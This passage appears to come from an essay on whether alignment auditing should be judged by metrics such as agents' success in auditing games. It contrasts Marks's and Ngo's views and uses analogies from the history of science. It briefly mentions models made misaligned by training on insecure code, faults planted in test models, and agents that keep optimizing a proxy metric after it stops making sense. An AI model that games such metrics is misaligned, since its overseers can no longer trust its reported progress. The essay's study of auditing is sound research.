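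Progress on either approach would be easier to see with tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only an expert can grade, and research projects finished too recently to be in an agent's training data. They also suggest testing agents directly on forecasting sets of correlated events. Another idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score these by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Each test would give a number to plot, but that number would again be a proxy.

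Few such curves exist yet. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is too little data on how well models do at tasks nobody can verify, and that he wished he could look the curves up on a website. He still expects models to become good at such tasks, with a lag of less than a few years behind their progress on verifiable ones. People could then have capable research agents before they can reliably tell how good the agents' judgment is.

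### Would a bad metric be worse than none?

Marks sees the lack of a score as a defect. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he argues that without shared measures of progress, a small group of prominent researchers decides what matters, and its members disagree. Researchers get a clear signal about a project only when people react to the finished paper. He proposes measuring progress by agents' success rate in auditing games. Someone developing a tool to compare two versions of a model could then test whether it helps an agent discover, for instance, that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned, instead of judging whether the tool's output looks sensible.

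Richard Ngo objected in the comments that most of these symptoms are healthy. He argued that newcomers ought to be unsure what to work on because alignment is confusing, and that judging research for oneself is a scientist's central skill. In his view, science gets its authority from powerful new predictions, and people who know in advance which number they want to raise are doing engineering. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and fears they will instead optimize proxies that somebody else designed.

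Marks agrees with Ngo that bad metrics are worse than none. But he says he isn't calling for metrics in general, and he complains that Ngo never explains what is wrong with this one. He also points out that Ngo's argument would count equally against setting a field any concrete problem, whether or not the result is a number.

Ngo and Marks both appeal to the history of science. Ngo's examples are Galileo, Darwin and Einstein. He argues that predicting which open problems in biology natural selection would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory, and that if physicists after Galileo had settled on a number to improve, they would have missed most of what followed. Marks's example is the atomic bomb. The physicists of 1945 proved that their insights were real by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

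Marks wants his metric both to check insights and to guide a field's research, and he recognizes that these are different uses. The bomb example supports only the first. Energy per gram was an excellent test of nuclear physics once the theory existed, but it would have been a poor guide to finding the theory. Someone trying to maximize it in 1900 would have worked on chemical explosives, because nobody had yet discovered the atomic nucleus.

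The history of astronomy gives some support to each side. When Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets' orbits, his predictions of their positions were not much more accurate than Ptolemy's. An astronomer who judged theories by prediction error would have seen little progress in one of the most important changes in astronomy. Yet Kepler found prediction error very useful. He gave up a model of Mars's orbit because its predictions were off by eight arcminutes, and the elliptical orbits he arrived at were far more accurate. A metric can therefore fail to reflect a change in the basic theory and still be indispensable for working out the details afterwards.

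It is still uncertain which of these situations alignment auditing is in. Fabien Roger suspects that progress in auditing will come from a few techniques that each solve one part of the problem, whereas capabilities research often accumulates many small gains. If he is right, a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than one that finds a fault no earlier method could. Marks takes the gradual score more seriously, but he accepts that the test models would have to change as AI does and should include natural faults as well as planted ones.

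Ngo's objection is stronger when agents do the research. A person who notices that a metric no longer makes sense can stop using it, but an agent rewarded for raising the metric has a reason to continue. Wen and colleagues suggest giving agents the well-specified problems so that people have more time for vague and risky ideas. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people who don't work on the hardest questions can't tell how well an automated researcher is doing, which is another reason to keep people on those questions. A laboratory that followed this advice would have to keep funding research whose progress it couldn't plot on a scaling curve.
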